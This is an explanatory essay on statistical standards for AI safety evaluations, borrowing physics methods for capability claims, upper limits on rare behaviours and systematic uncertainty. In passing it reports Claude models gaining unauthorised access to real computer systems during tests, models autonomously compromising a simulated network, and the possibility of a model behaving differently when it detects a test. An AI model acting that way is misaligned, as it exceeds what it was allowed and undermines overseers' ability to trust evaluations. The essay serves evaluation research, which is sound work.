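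In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network without human help. The institute had secured the network and had not deliberately left a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

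A p-value would add almost nothing here. The background is practically zero, because a system without the skill would hardly ever get into a secured network by luck. A physicist whose expected background was 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ events would reach five sigma with a single event. The first success therefore made luck an implausible explanation, and the other 22 showed that the result was repeatable. The statistician R. A. Fisher also asked for this kind of repeatability. In a passage that Mayo quotes in *Experimental Flukes and Statistical Modeling in the Higgs Discovery*, he counts a phenomenon as demonstrable once we know how to conduct an experiment that rarely fails to show it.

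A few successes can show that a model is able to do something while leaving its success rate very uncertain. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed an attack on an easier network in 3 of 10 attempts. That showed the model could do it, but the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 7% to 65%. A model that succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts could still have a true rate of 78%, since at that rate it would succeed 12 times in a row 5% of the time. Even a 7% success rate would worry the owner of a similar network.

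An evaluator still has to settle exactly which ability the success demonstrates. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and no human team was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave the models a head start. These conditions limit the claim to an undefended network and a favourable starting point, though they do not make the successes lucky. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures serve as a control, since a fault that let any visitor in would presumably have let that model in too. The institute expects the models to be capable of more than the test showed and called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

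Evaluators often publish both kinds of claim side by side. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once, and that its average success rate on a different set of tests was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra attempts tend to raise the first figure but not the second. A system that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 20, so a count of challenges solved means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the system had. Extra attempts also make a false success more likely. A grader that wrongly passes one in 100 failed attempts has a 63% chance of passing at least one if it grades 100 of them. Evaluators should therefore read the record of the successful run before announcing that a model can do something.

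### A p-value of one in 100 million

Suppose a system without the ability being tested would pass a task by luck 1% of the time, and a new model passes it in all four attempts. The p-value is 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or 5.6 sigma, which exceeds the physicists' standard for discovering a new particle. Three passes in three attempts would have given 4.8 sigma.

The calculation accounts only for luck. A system without the ability could also pass because the answer was in its training data, or because the grader accepts any output in the right format. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the test has a flaw that would let an incapable system pass every time. The probability of four passes without the ability is then about 0.001, which is 100,000 times larger than 10⁻⁸. This corresponds to 3.1 sigma instead of 5.6, although it is not strictly a p-value because it includes a degree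 of belief about the test.

More attempts at the same task would not help, because after two passes the probability of luck is already 10⁻⁴, well below the probability of a flaw, and the same flaw would affect every further pass. A second task with a separate source and grader would help much more. If it also has a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, and the two flaws are unrelated, the chance that both tasks are flawed is one in a million. The Higgs teams' two detectors served the same purpose.

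OpenAI ran a check of this kind on GPT-6 Astra. The company was concerned that answers to an existing cybersecurity benchmark had leaked, so it built a new one from 20 security flaws made public more recently. The model again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes a leak a less likely explanation for its earlier score. Twenty flaws are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but they were enough for this check.

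### The price of five sigma for a success rate

Luck is a much stronger rival when a task is easy to pass by guessing. Suppose each question has two possible answers, so that a guesser scores 50%, and a model's true rate is 60%. The standard error of a guesser's score on n independent questions is 0.5/√n. For the 10-point difference to equal five standard errors,

0.1 = 5 × 0.5/√n

so √n = 25 and n = 625. A one-sided test at the 5% level, which requires only 1.645 standard errors, would need 68.

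With 625 questions, the evaluator has only about a 50% chance of reaching five sigma, because a model with a true rate of 60% will score below 60% about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 850 questions. If the questions came in the families of ten described earlier, with a design effect of 3.7, the evaluator would need about 2,300 to match the precision of 625 independent ones.

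Comparing two good models is harder still. Detecting the 3-point difference in the earlier example takes about 1,400 questions at the 5% level and would take about 6,100 at five sigma. On a 500-question benchmark, one model would have to lead by about nine points before its developer could call it better.

Hardly any evaluator could meet the five-sigma standard, and most of the reasons for it are weak when the claim is that a new model is slightly better than an old one. Such an improvement is not surprising, and if an evaluator ranks two similar models wrongly, some users will choose the slightly worse one until the next comparison. A 95% interval for the difference is usually adequate if the evaluator chose the comparison in advance. Rosenfeld's argument does apply to a developer who compares many models on many benchmarks and publishes only the wins, but the remedy is to adjust for the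 number of comparisons.

### What a mistake costs

Physicists require five sigma to claim a discovery but only 95% confidence, or 1.645 sigma, to exclude a signal. Grosso and colleagues explain the difference by the consequences of a mistake. A false discovery leads physicists to reorganise their experiments and theories around a particle that does not exist, whereas somebody will find a wrongly excluded particle with more data.

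Just after the Higgs announcement, the statistician Dennis Lindley asked why physicists demanded such extreme evidence. As Mayo recounts, Lindley thought five sigma made sense only if the particle had been extremely improbable beforehand or a false announcement would have dire consequences, and neither seemed true to him. Mayo answers that physicists had seen too many bumps in their data disappear, but agrees that a stricter test is less able to detect real effects and that the right balance depends on the context. Robert Cousins, who worked on one of the Higgs experiments, mentioned the same two considerations to Symmetry, prior belief and the consequences of an error. He said the teams had waited because a mistake could have weakened confidence in the whole research programme.

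Physicists worry less about missing a real effect than about claiming a false one, but in AI safety a miss may be the more harmful mistake. If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, its developer may release it without adequate safeguards, and the people who discover the error may be the victims of an attack. OpenAI acted on this reasoning before it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk, "Critical", includes models that can attack well-defended real systems without human help. Preliminary tests did not prove that the model belonged in this category, but OpenAI decided that it "cannot rule out" the possibility, so it strengthened its testing of safeguards.

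In Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory of testing, a test can raise a false alarm, with probability α, or miss a real effect, with probability β. For a given amount of data, the evaluator can reduce one only by increasing the other. Suppose a test has 100 independent tasks, and a harmless model passes 50% of them on average while a dangerous one passes 60%. The evaluator raises an alarm if the model passes at least a certain number. In the table, half of all models are dangerous, and the less serious kind of mistake counts as one unit of loss.

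| Passes needed for an alarm | False alarms (α) | Misses (β) | Average cost if a miss costs 10 | Average cost if a false alarm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% | 2% | 0.35 | 2.71 |
| 56 | 14% | 18% | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 61 | 2% | 54% | 2.70 | 0.36 |
| 75 (five sigma) | 0.00003% | 99.9% | 4.99 | 0.50 |

The best threshold follows from the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed score for a dangerous model divided by its probability for a harmless one. If π is the share of models that are dangerous, the evaluator minimises the average cost by raising an alarm whenever

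likelihood ratio > [(1 − π) × cost of a false alarm] / [π × cost of a miss]

In this example the ratio is about 1 at 55 passes, and each additional pass multiplies it by 1.5. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the alarm should start at 56 passes. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it should start at 50, and if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, at 61. Waiting for 75 passes would be right only if a false alarm were at least 2,200 times as bad as a miss, or if dangerous models were correspondingly rare. These figures illustrate Lindley's objection. A safety evaluator who adopted five sigma on this test would miss 999 out of every 1,000 dangerous models.

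No one knows the harm from each kind of error or the share of dangerous models this precisely, but rough values are enough to show that the physicists' threshold can be far off. Using more tasks also makes it easier to avoid both false alarms and misses. With 625 tasks and an alarm at 344 passes, both error rates are below 1%. With a five-sigma threshold on the same tasks, the evaluator would still miss half of the dangerous models.

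Evaluators still have good reasons to be strict about false alarms. The lowest threshold in the table flags more than half of all harmless models, and developers and governments would soon ignore an institute whose warnings were so often wrong. A false alarm can also keep a useful model from people who would use it to defend their networks. Evaluators can get as enthusiastic as bubble-chamber physicists did, and they can try many prompts, tools and scoring methods before settling on a striking result.

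Physicists use more than one threshold. According to Mayo's summary of their practice, they treat two sigma as a reason to collect more data and five sigma as a reason to infer a discovery. Grosso and colleagues recommend a similar division for computer programs that search data for anything unusual. A program's finding should only prompt a targeted search on independent data, and the result of that search should then have to meet the full standard for discovery.

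An evaluator could likewise respond to weak evidence with precautions and further tests, and keep a strict threshold for publicly announcing a dangerous ability. Further tests are less of a burden for evaluators than they were for Rosenfeld's contemporaries, who might have spent a year and a million dollars on the experiment they had to repeat. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days.

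Evaluators need a separate standard for declaring a model safe. If they borrowed the 95% confidence level that physicists use for exclusions, they would accept clearing up to one dangerous model in 20. In the example with 100 tasks, they would clear any model that passed 51 or fewer. They would then clear about 4% of dangerous models and fail to clear 38% of harmless ones.

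## What can be ruled out when a dangerous behaviour was never seen?

An evaluator who clears a model usually relies only on tests in which the dangerous behaviour did not appear. A *negative claim* is a claim that a capability or harmful behaviour is absent or below a stated rate. No finite test can show that the rate is zero, but a test in which the behaviour never appears makes high rates implausible, and the evaluator can calculate how high a rate remains plausible. Most searches in particle physics also find nothing and end in an upper limit.

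### The limit after a clean test

Suppose a model shows the behaviour in a share p of independent trials. The probability that it never appears in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials the limit is 1.0%. When p is small, the formula is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. It equals the physicists' limit of 3.00 expected events after a count of zero, divided by the number of trials.

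The formula can also be solved for the number of clean trials needed to exclude a given rate. Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299, excluding 0.1% takes 2,995 and excluding 0.01% takes 29,956. Even so, about one in 20 models with a true rate of 1% would show no dangerous behaviour in 299 trials.

A low limit on the rate of a behaviour can still allow a lot of harm. If a developer excludes rates above 0.1% and people then use the model a million times, the behaviour could still occur 1,000 times. Lowering the limit to one expected occurrence in a million uses would take about 3 million trials in which the behaviour never appears. If even one occurrence would be unacceptable, the evaluator might want 95% confidence that the chance of any occurrence in a million uses is below 5%, which would take about 58 million such trials.

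### What counts as a trial

The formula assumes independent trials. If the 300 tasks come from 30 families of ten, with the earlier correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 81 independent tasks, and the limit rises from 1.0% to 3.6%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that using an effective sample size in this formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends modelling the dependence directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives each family its own failure rate and, with the same correlation, produces a limit of 2.3%. If every family passed or failed as a unit, there would be only 30 trials and the limit would be 9.5%.

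Evaluators cannot tell which figure is right from a test with no failures, because they measure correlation by seeing which failures occur together. They have to get the correlation from other data, as Qiu proposed.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a method for detecting faults in a simulated decision-making system to see how often it reported a fault that was not there. The simulator ran about 3.5 million episodes, but they calculated the upper limit on the false-report rate from the 20 separate components they could examine. None produced a stable false report, so the limit is 13.9%. Counting each component once for every operating condition in which they could test it gives 54 units and a limit of 5.4%, which they offer only as a description. They left 18 of the 72 combinations of component and condition unscored because the system had visited those parts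 too rarely for a fault to show, and scoring them as "no fault found" would have treated missing evidence as a good result.

The same problem arises with transcripts of real AI systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts with internet access that this scan had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. The first scan gives a rate of about one in 47,000, and the wider scan gives about one in 120 million. Many of the added transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach a real system, so they were not trials of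 this behaviour, and the lower rate is less reassuring than it looks.

### Choosing between a limit and a measurement

Physicists don't know before an experiment whether they will find a signal, and many used to look at the data before deciding whether to report a measurement or only an upper limit. In *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, Feldman and Cousins call this *flip-flopping* and show that it makes the stated confidence level wrong.

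In their example, a physicist measures a quantity that cannot be negative, with a normally distributed error of one unit. If the result is below three units, the physicist publishes a 90% upper limit, and otherwise a two-sided 90% interval. Either procedure would capture the true value 90% of the time if the physicist always used it. But suppose the true value is 2. The upper limit is too low when the measurement is more than 1.28 units below the truth, which happens 10% of the time. The two-sided interval is too high when the measurement is more than 1.64 units above the truth, which happens another 5% of the time. So the combined procedure captures the true value only 85% of the time. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to validating AI methods in physics, still tells physicists to choose the type of interval before they look at the data.

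Feldman and Cousins made the choice unnecessary by finding one rule that produces both kinds of interval. For a counting experiment with an expected background of 3 events, it works as follows:

1. Take a possible signal, such as s = 0.5.
2. For every count n, calculate its probability if s = 0.5, and its probability under the signal that fits that count best. The best-fitting signal is n − 3, or zero if n is below 3.
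3. Divide the first probability by the second.
4. Accept counts in order of this ratio, starting with the highest, until their total probability under s = 0.5 reaches at least 90%.
5. Repeat for every other possible signal. The interval contains every s whose accepted counts include the number observed.

The ratio matters, for example, when the count is zero. If s = 0.5, the probability of that count is only 3.0%, so an ordinary 90% upper limit would reject that signal. But no other value of s makes a count of zero much more likely, since even s = 0 gives it a probability of only 5.0%. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.61, which is high enough to include zero in the accepted counts for s = 0.5, which run from 0 to 6.

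With this background, five events give an interval from 0 to 6.99, which is an upper limit, while six give 0.15 to 8.47, which is a measurement, so the physicist never has to choose which of the two to report. The upper limit is slightly looser as a result. With no events and no background, it is 2.44 at 90% confidence instead of the ordinary 2.30.

Evaluators flip-flop too if they report a one-sided limit when a behaviour never appears and an ordinary two-sided interval when it does. This lowers coverage only slightly, from 95% to about 94% at worst. Evaluators can avoid the problem by always using the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which raises the upper limit for 0 occurrences in 300 trials from 1.0% to 1.2%.

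### When the background is unusually low

A different problem appears when chance produces fewer background events than expected. Suppose physicists expect 3.5 background events and observe none. The 95% upper limit on signal and background together is 3.0, so subtracting the background leaves an upper limit of −0.5 on the signal. Taken literally, this excludes every possible signal, including no signal. The physicists were just unlucky, since an expected background of 3.5 produces no events 3% of the time.

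The Feldman–Cousins interval is never empty. For this result it runs from 0 to 1.06 at 90% confidence. An experiment with no background would have an upper limit of 2.44, so the noisier experiment appears to set the stricter limit. Feldman and Cousins reply that this seems unfair only to readers who mistake a confidence interval for a statement of how probable each signal value is.

Many physicists prefer the *CLs method*, which the LEP experiments at CERN introduced, as *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) recounts. For a simple count, it divides two probabilities:

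CLs = P(n or fewer events if the signal exists) / P(n or fewer events from background alone)

Physicists exclude a signal only if this ratio is below 0.05. With b = 3.5 and n = 0, the numerator is e^−(s+3.5) and the denominator is e^−3.5, so CLs = e^−s. The background cancels, and the limit on s is 3.0, where e^−s = 0.05. Seeing no events despite an expected background of 3.5 therefore no longer gives a tighter limit than seeing none in a background-free experiment.

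The ratio also helps prevent researchers from excluding a signal that their experiment could not have detected. If a signal would hardly change the expected count, an ordinary test at the 5% level still excludes it by chance about 5% of the time. With CLs, the numerator and denominator are nearly equal in this case, so the ratio stays near 1 and the signal is not excluded. Lyons adds that "disfavored" might be a better word than "excluded" at a threshold this lax.

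This protection makes the limits weaker than 95% coverage requires, and *Frequentist limit setting in effective field theories* (2015) points out that the method does not aim for exact coverage. *Combined CDF and D0 Upper Limits on Standard Model Higgs Boson Production* (2011) compares CLs with a rival method, which uses the ordinary limit but does not let it fall below a floor set by the experiment's sensitivity. The rival would have made the range of Higgs masses that the two teams expected to exclude about 40% wider. They kept CLs, partly because the rival made more false exclusions and its floor was arbitrary. They also valued CLs as a check on their Bayesian limits. For a single count with a known background, CLs gives exactly the Bayesian limit with a uniform prior, so in the earlier example of five events and a background of 4.5, the limit would be 6.6 instead of 6.0.

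In an AI evaluation, a grader's false flags act as background. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts should raise 3.5 false flags on average when it reads 350 of them. If it raises none, subtracting 3.5 from the limit would give the same nonsensical result as in the physics example, whereas CLs gives a limit of 3.0 events in 350 trials, or 0.9%. The evaluator should also check whether the grader was working, since it had only a 3% chance of raising no flags.

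Unlike physicists, evaluators can often read a flagged transcript and decide whether the behaviour really occurred. When there are only a few flags, reading them all is better than subtracting an expected number of false positives. CLs is more useful when there are thousands of flags or when reviewers cannot tell real cases from false ones.

### Could the test have found it?

A physicist who reports a limit also needs to report what limit the experiment was expected to give. *Limit setting procedures and theoretical uncertainties in Higgs boson searches* (2012) describes how physicists calculate this *expected limit*. They simulate many experiments that contain only background, calculate the limit from each, and show the spread beside the observed limit. With b = 3.5, the median simulated experiment has three events, for which CLs gives a limit of 5.2. A reader who sees an observed limit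 of 3.0 beside an expected 5.2 knows that luck accounts for much of the difference. Feldman and Cousins recommend reporting a similar figure, the sensitivity, which is the average limit from experiments without a signal. In their example, physicists expect 3.5 background events and count two, so they would report a limit of 2.7 and a sensitivity of 4.6.

If an AI evaluation has no false flags and the model never shows the behaviour, the expected limit is 3/n. Calculating the expected limit is more useful when the model does show the behaviour, but at an acceptably low rate. Suppose an evaluator wants to exclude a rate of 1%, and the true rate is 0.1%. Only 74% of such models would complete 299 trials without showing the behaviour, so about a quarter would fail even though their true rate is a tenth of the one being excluded. With 473 trials, the evaluator can allow one occurrence and still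 exclude 1% at 95% confidence, and 92% of these models would pass.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi base negative claims on this kind of calculation. The evaluator sets a safety threshold, works out in advance how often the test would succeed, and then tests whether the true rate is below the threshold. When they applied their tests to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings came from too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

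They also propose a sequential test, which can stop early and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. After each trial, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio between a dangerous rate and an acceptable one. If these rates are 1% and 0.1%, each trial without the behaviour multiplies the ratio by 0.991, and each trial with it multiplies the ratio by 10. With about the same error rates as the 473-trial test, the evaluator could clear the model after 322 trials if the behaviour never appeared, or after about 580 if it appeared once.

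The limit from a clean result also depends on how reliably the grader detects the behaviour. If it catches only 80% of real cases, no flags in 300 transcripts gives a limit of 1.2% instead of 1.0%. Evaluators can estimate this detection rate by planting known examples, but they need many for a precise estimate. By the exact formula, a grader that catches all 20 planted cases could still miss up to 13.9% of such cases. Feldman and Cousins ask physicists to publish the corresponding number, which converts observed events into the quantity of interest and includes the detector's efficiency.

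Some tests are too easy to set a useful limit. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, June 2026) describes an attempt to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not set a bound without harder tasks. METR still judged, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

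### How much a clean result should change beliefs

A limit excludes rates but doesn't measure how strongly a clean result favours a safer model over a more dangerous one. Kaur measures this with likelihood ratios for *red-team* tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs. Kaur compares a harm rate with half that rate, because halving a harm is a common claim in safety reports.

AdvBench, a well-known benchmark, has 520 prompts. If none of them produces harm, the likelihood ratio for a harm rate of 0.1% against one of 0.05% is 0.77, so an evaluator who began with even odds would lower their belief in the higher rate from 50% to 44%. If one prompt produced harm, the ratio would be 1.54 and the belief would rise to 61%. Neither result is strong evidence, but the result with one failure would shift the belief more.

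At rates above 0.13%, the order reverses, and a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds of the lower rate over the higher by about 14. A single failure also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times.

The table shows how many clean, independent trials Kaur calculates for different standards of evidence.

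| What a clean result has to do | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds towards half the rate by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Exclude the rate at 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The eight test suites that Kaur examined contain between 250 and 2,100 items. A clean result on the largest, meaning the behaviour never appeared, would meet every standard for ruling out a rate of 1%, but only the weakest standard for ruling out 0.1%. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot shift the odds by even a factor of 2 at rates below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that evaluators who suspect a catastrophic behaviour occurs at such low rates should stop asking for larger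 benchmarks and look for other evidence.

This boundary depends on the budget and the comparison. About half as many trials would be enough if the comparison were with a model that never shows the behaviour, rather than one that shows it half as often. A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can move the boundary much further. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would make a dangerous model nine times less likely relative to an acceptable one. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match that at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't show that an attack's failure is informative.

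Each campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert tries a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the earlier answers. To learn how often a campaign succeeds against dangerous models, evaluators need a *positive control*, a model they know to have the capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would make the control misleading.

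Even a large and sensitive test is evidence about real use only if there is some reason to think the two are alike. When Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. A more informative comparison would use a large collection of real attacks, but Kaur could not find a public one.

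### Splitting a long task into stages

Many of the most dangerous tasks take several steps, so an AI system may almost never complete one in testing. Evaluators can divide such a task into milestones and test the system from a prepared starting point at each. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what these tests show when the dangerous behaviour is never seen.

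In their example, a task has four milestones, and the system fails all ten of its attempts at each one. They ask, with 97.5% confidence, how many more attempts at individual milestones it could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. The worst case consistent with the 40 failures is a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone, which gives a 0.088⁴, or 0.006%, chance of passing all four in a row.

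If any failure sends the system back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. In 169 attempts such a run could begin at 166 points, and 166 × 0.006% is about 1%, so the result certifies up to 169 attempts. If the system keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same 40 failures certify just ten attempts. An evaluator who reports the clean result therefore also needs to say how far a failure sets the attacker back.

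Splitting the task into stages gives a much lower limit on its success rate, provided that each stage's rate holds whatever happened in the earlier stages. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would limit its success rate only to 8.8% at the same confidence, compared with 0.006% from multiplying the rates for the four separate stages. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which a hidden condition makes a system pass every stage or none. The system would then complete the whole task as often as it passes a single stage, so the limit would go back to 8.8%. A good plan could have this effect, since a system that finds one may do well at every later stage.

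The calculation also assumes that the system can't skip a milestone or find another route, and that it is no more likely to succeed from a position it reached itself than from one prepared for it. The test does not check these assumptions. Physicists multiply probabilities too, but they can usually test whether the parts of a detector work independently.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

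Another way to go beyond the rule of three is to extrapolate from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) using a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request every time in testing may still have a small chance of complying, and that chance differs from query to query. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

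They found that the highest elicitation probability, the chance that the riskiest query produces the behaviour, grows regularly with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of about two in a billion, and the riskiest of 1,000 has about eight in 10 million. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −20 and −14, so multiplying the number of queries by ten multiplies the logarithm by 0.7. If the pattern continues, the logarithm for the riskiest of 10,000 queries will be −9.8, a probability of about one in 18,000. For 100,000 queries it will be −6.9, or about one in 950. A test of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have shown the behaviour.

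The researchers make a forecast by fitting this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in a test and extending it. The method relies on a theory about the largest values in random samples, similar to the one hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. The researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried to predict the results of large samples from small ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

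However, the errors can be large. Across all settings in the test of worst-case queries, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, yet the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here, and the forecast, unlike a 95% limit, comes with no guarantee of how often it will be too low.

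Three conditions have to hold for the extrapolation to work:

- *Real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.* Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who do not adapt. A real attacker who learns from refusals would quickly move outside the tested distribution.
- *The ten riskiest queries show the shape of the tail.* If a behaviour appears only after a trigger found in one query in a million, a test of 1,000 will probably contain no such query, and the others may give no warning.
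- *The calculated probability measures the harm.* The chance of one exact sentence is easy to compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of rare events with fewer trials, though it does not test these forecasts. Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes about 10 million ordinary trials. The method instead breaks the rare event into stages, each reached by about one in ten cases from the previous stage, so the probability of reaching the fifth is about one in 100,000. With 20,000 samples per stage, this takes about 100,000 samples. The method needs a score for how close each case is to failure, which the researchers learn from examples of failures. For attacks on a language model, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average,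 though the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%. Because the method needs labelled failures, it is better suited to measuring a rare behaviour that evaluators have already seen than to ruling out one they have not.

### Low risk without a limit

For the most serious risks, evaluators may have to rely on judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended, a problem known as *misalignment*. It rates this risk as low, up from "very low" previously, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The argument rests on eight connected claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much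 of the harm.

Tests in which the behaviour never appeared support parts of this argument, but no upper limit calculated from zero events could replace it. A catastrophe has to happen only once to do its damage, and it might happen in a situation that no test reproduced. Evaluators also cannot run independent trials of whether a company would catch a misaligned model in time.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the adequacy of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and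 based entirely on the internal version of the report.

Capability limits are hard to establish too, as METR's 38 tasks showed in June. In November, METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR agreed about misalignment mainly because of what the models could not yet do, so its agreement would not extend to a more capable model, even one that passed the same tests just as cleanly.

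## Can errors in the test itself be handled as physicists handle systematic uncertainty?

An evaluation can understate what a model can do because the prompts are poor, the time limit is short or the grader is too strict. Adding more tasks of the same kind does not remove this sort of error, so physicists would call it a systematic uncertainty. The error bars and upper limits described so far do not include it. Physicists include such uncertainties in the result by fitting them along with the quantity they want to measure. Evaluators can do the same where they have separate data on the source of the error.

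### Fitting the unknowns

To measure how often a rare process occurs, a physicist needs to know how many background events to expect and what share of real events the detector records, which is its *efficiency*. Physicists speak of systematic uncertainties in these quantities, while statisticians call the quantities *nuisance parameters*, because they affect the data but are not what the experiment is meant to measure. Whether a quantity is a nuisance parameter depends on the question, as *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* points out. The mass of the Higgs boson is a nuisance parameter in a study of how strongly the particle interacts with others, but it is the main result in a measurement of the mass. Xia (2018), in *Study of constraint and impact of a nuisance parameter*, mentions a Higgs measurement with 214 nuisance parameters.

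Physicists usually have a *side measurement* for each nuisance parameter, separate data that give a rough estimate of its value. To learn the background, for example, they count events in a region where they expect almost no signal. They multiply the likelihood of the main data by a *constraint term*, the likelihood of the side measurement. *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012), from the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, uses such terms for the detector's efficiency and energy scale, among other things. A fit can still move a nuisance parameter away from its measured value, but the constraint term falls as it does.

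The standard way to test a value of the main quantity, μ, is the *profile likelihood ratio*, which Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues (2010), in *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics*, define as

λ(μ) = L(μ, θ̂(μ)) / L(μ̂, θ̂)

Here θ stands for all the nuisance parameters. The denominator is the highest likelihood for any combination of μ and θ, reached at μ̂ and θ̂. In the numerator, the physicist fixes μ at the value under test and adjusts the nuisance parameters to θ̂(μ), the values that fit best for that μ. Each μ is therefore tested using the description of the detector that favours it most, given the side measurements. The ratio is 1 at the best-fitting μ and falls towards 0 as μ fits the data less well. Systematic uncertainty about θ makes the ratio fall more slowly, which widens the interval.

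Physicists use Wilks' theorem to turn the ratio into an interval. If the tested μ is the true one and there are enough data, t = −2 ln λ(μ) approximately follows the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. It is below 1 in 68% of experiments and below 3.84 in 95%, so the physicist keeps every μ whose t is under the chosen threshold. For a one-sided 95% upper limit, the threshold is 1.645², or 2.71. This distribution does not depend on the true values of the nuisance parameters (*Practical Statistics for the LHC*, 2015), so physicists can use the same threshold whatever the state of the detector.

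### Elicitation as a detector efficiency

*Elicitation* is the prompts, tools, training and computing budget that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. Suppose a model passes 12 of 60 independent tasks, and the evaluator suspects that better elicitation would have produced more passes. Let a be the model's true ability, meaning the share of such tasks it would pass with ideal elicitation, and e the share of that ability the evaluator's setup brings out. The expected pass rate is a × e, so e corresponds to a detector's efficiency.

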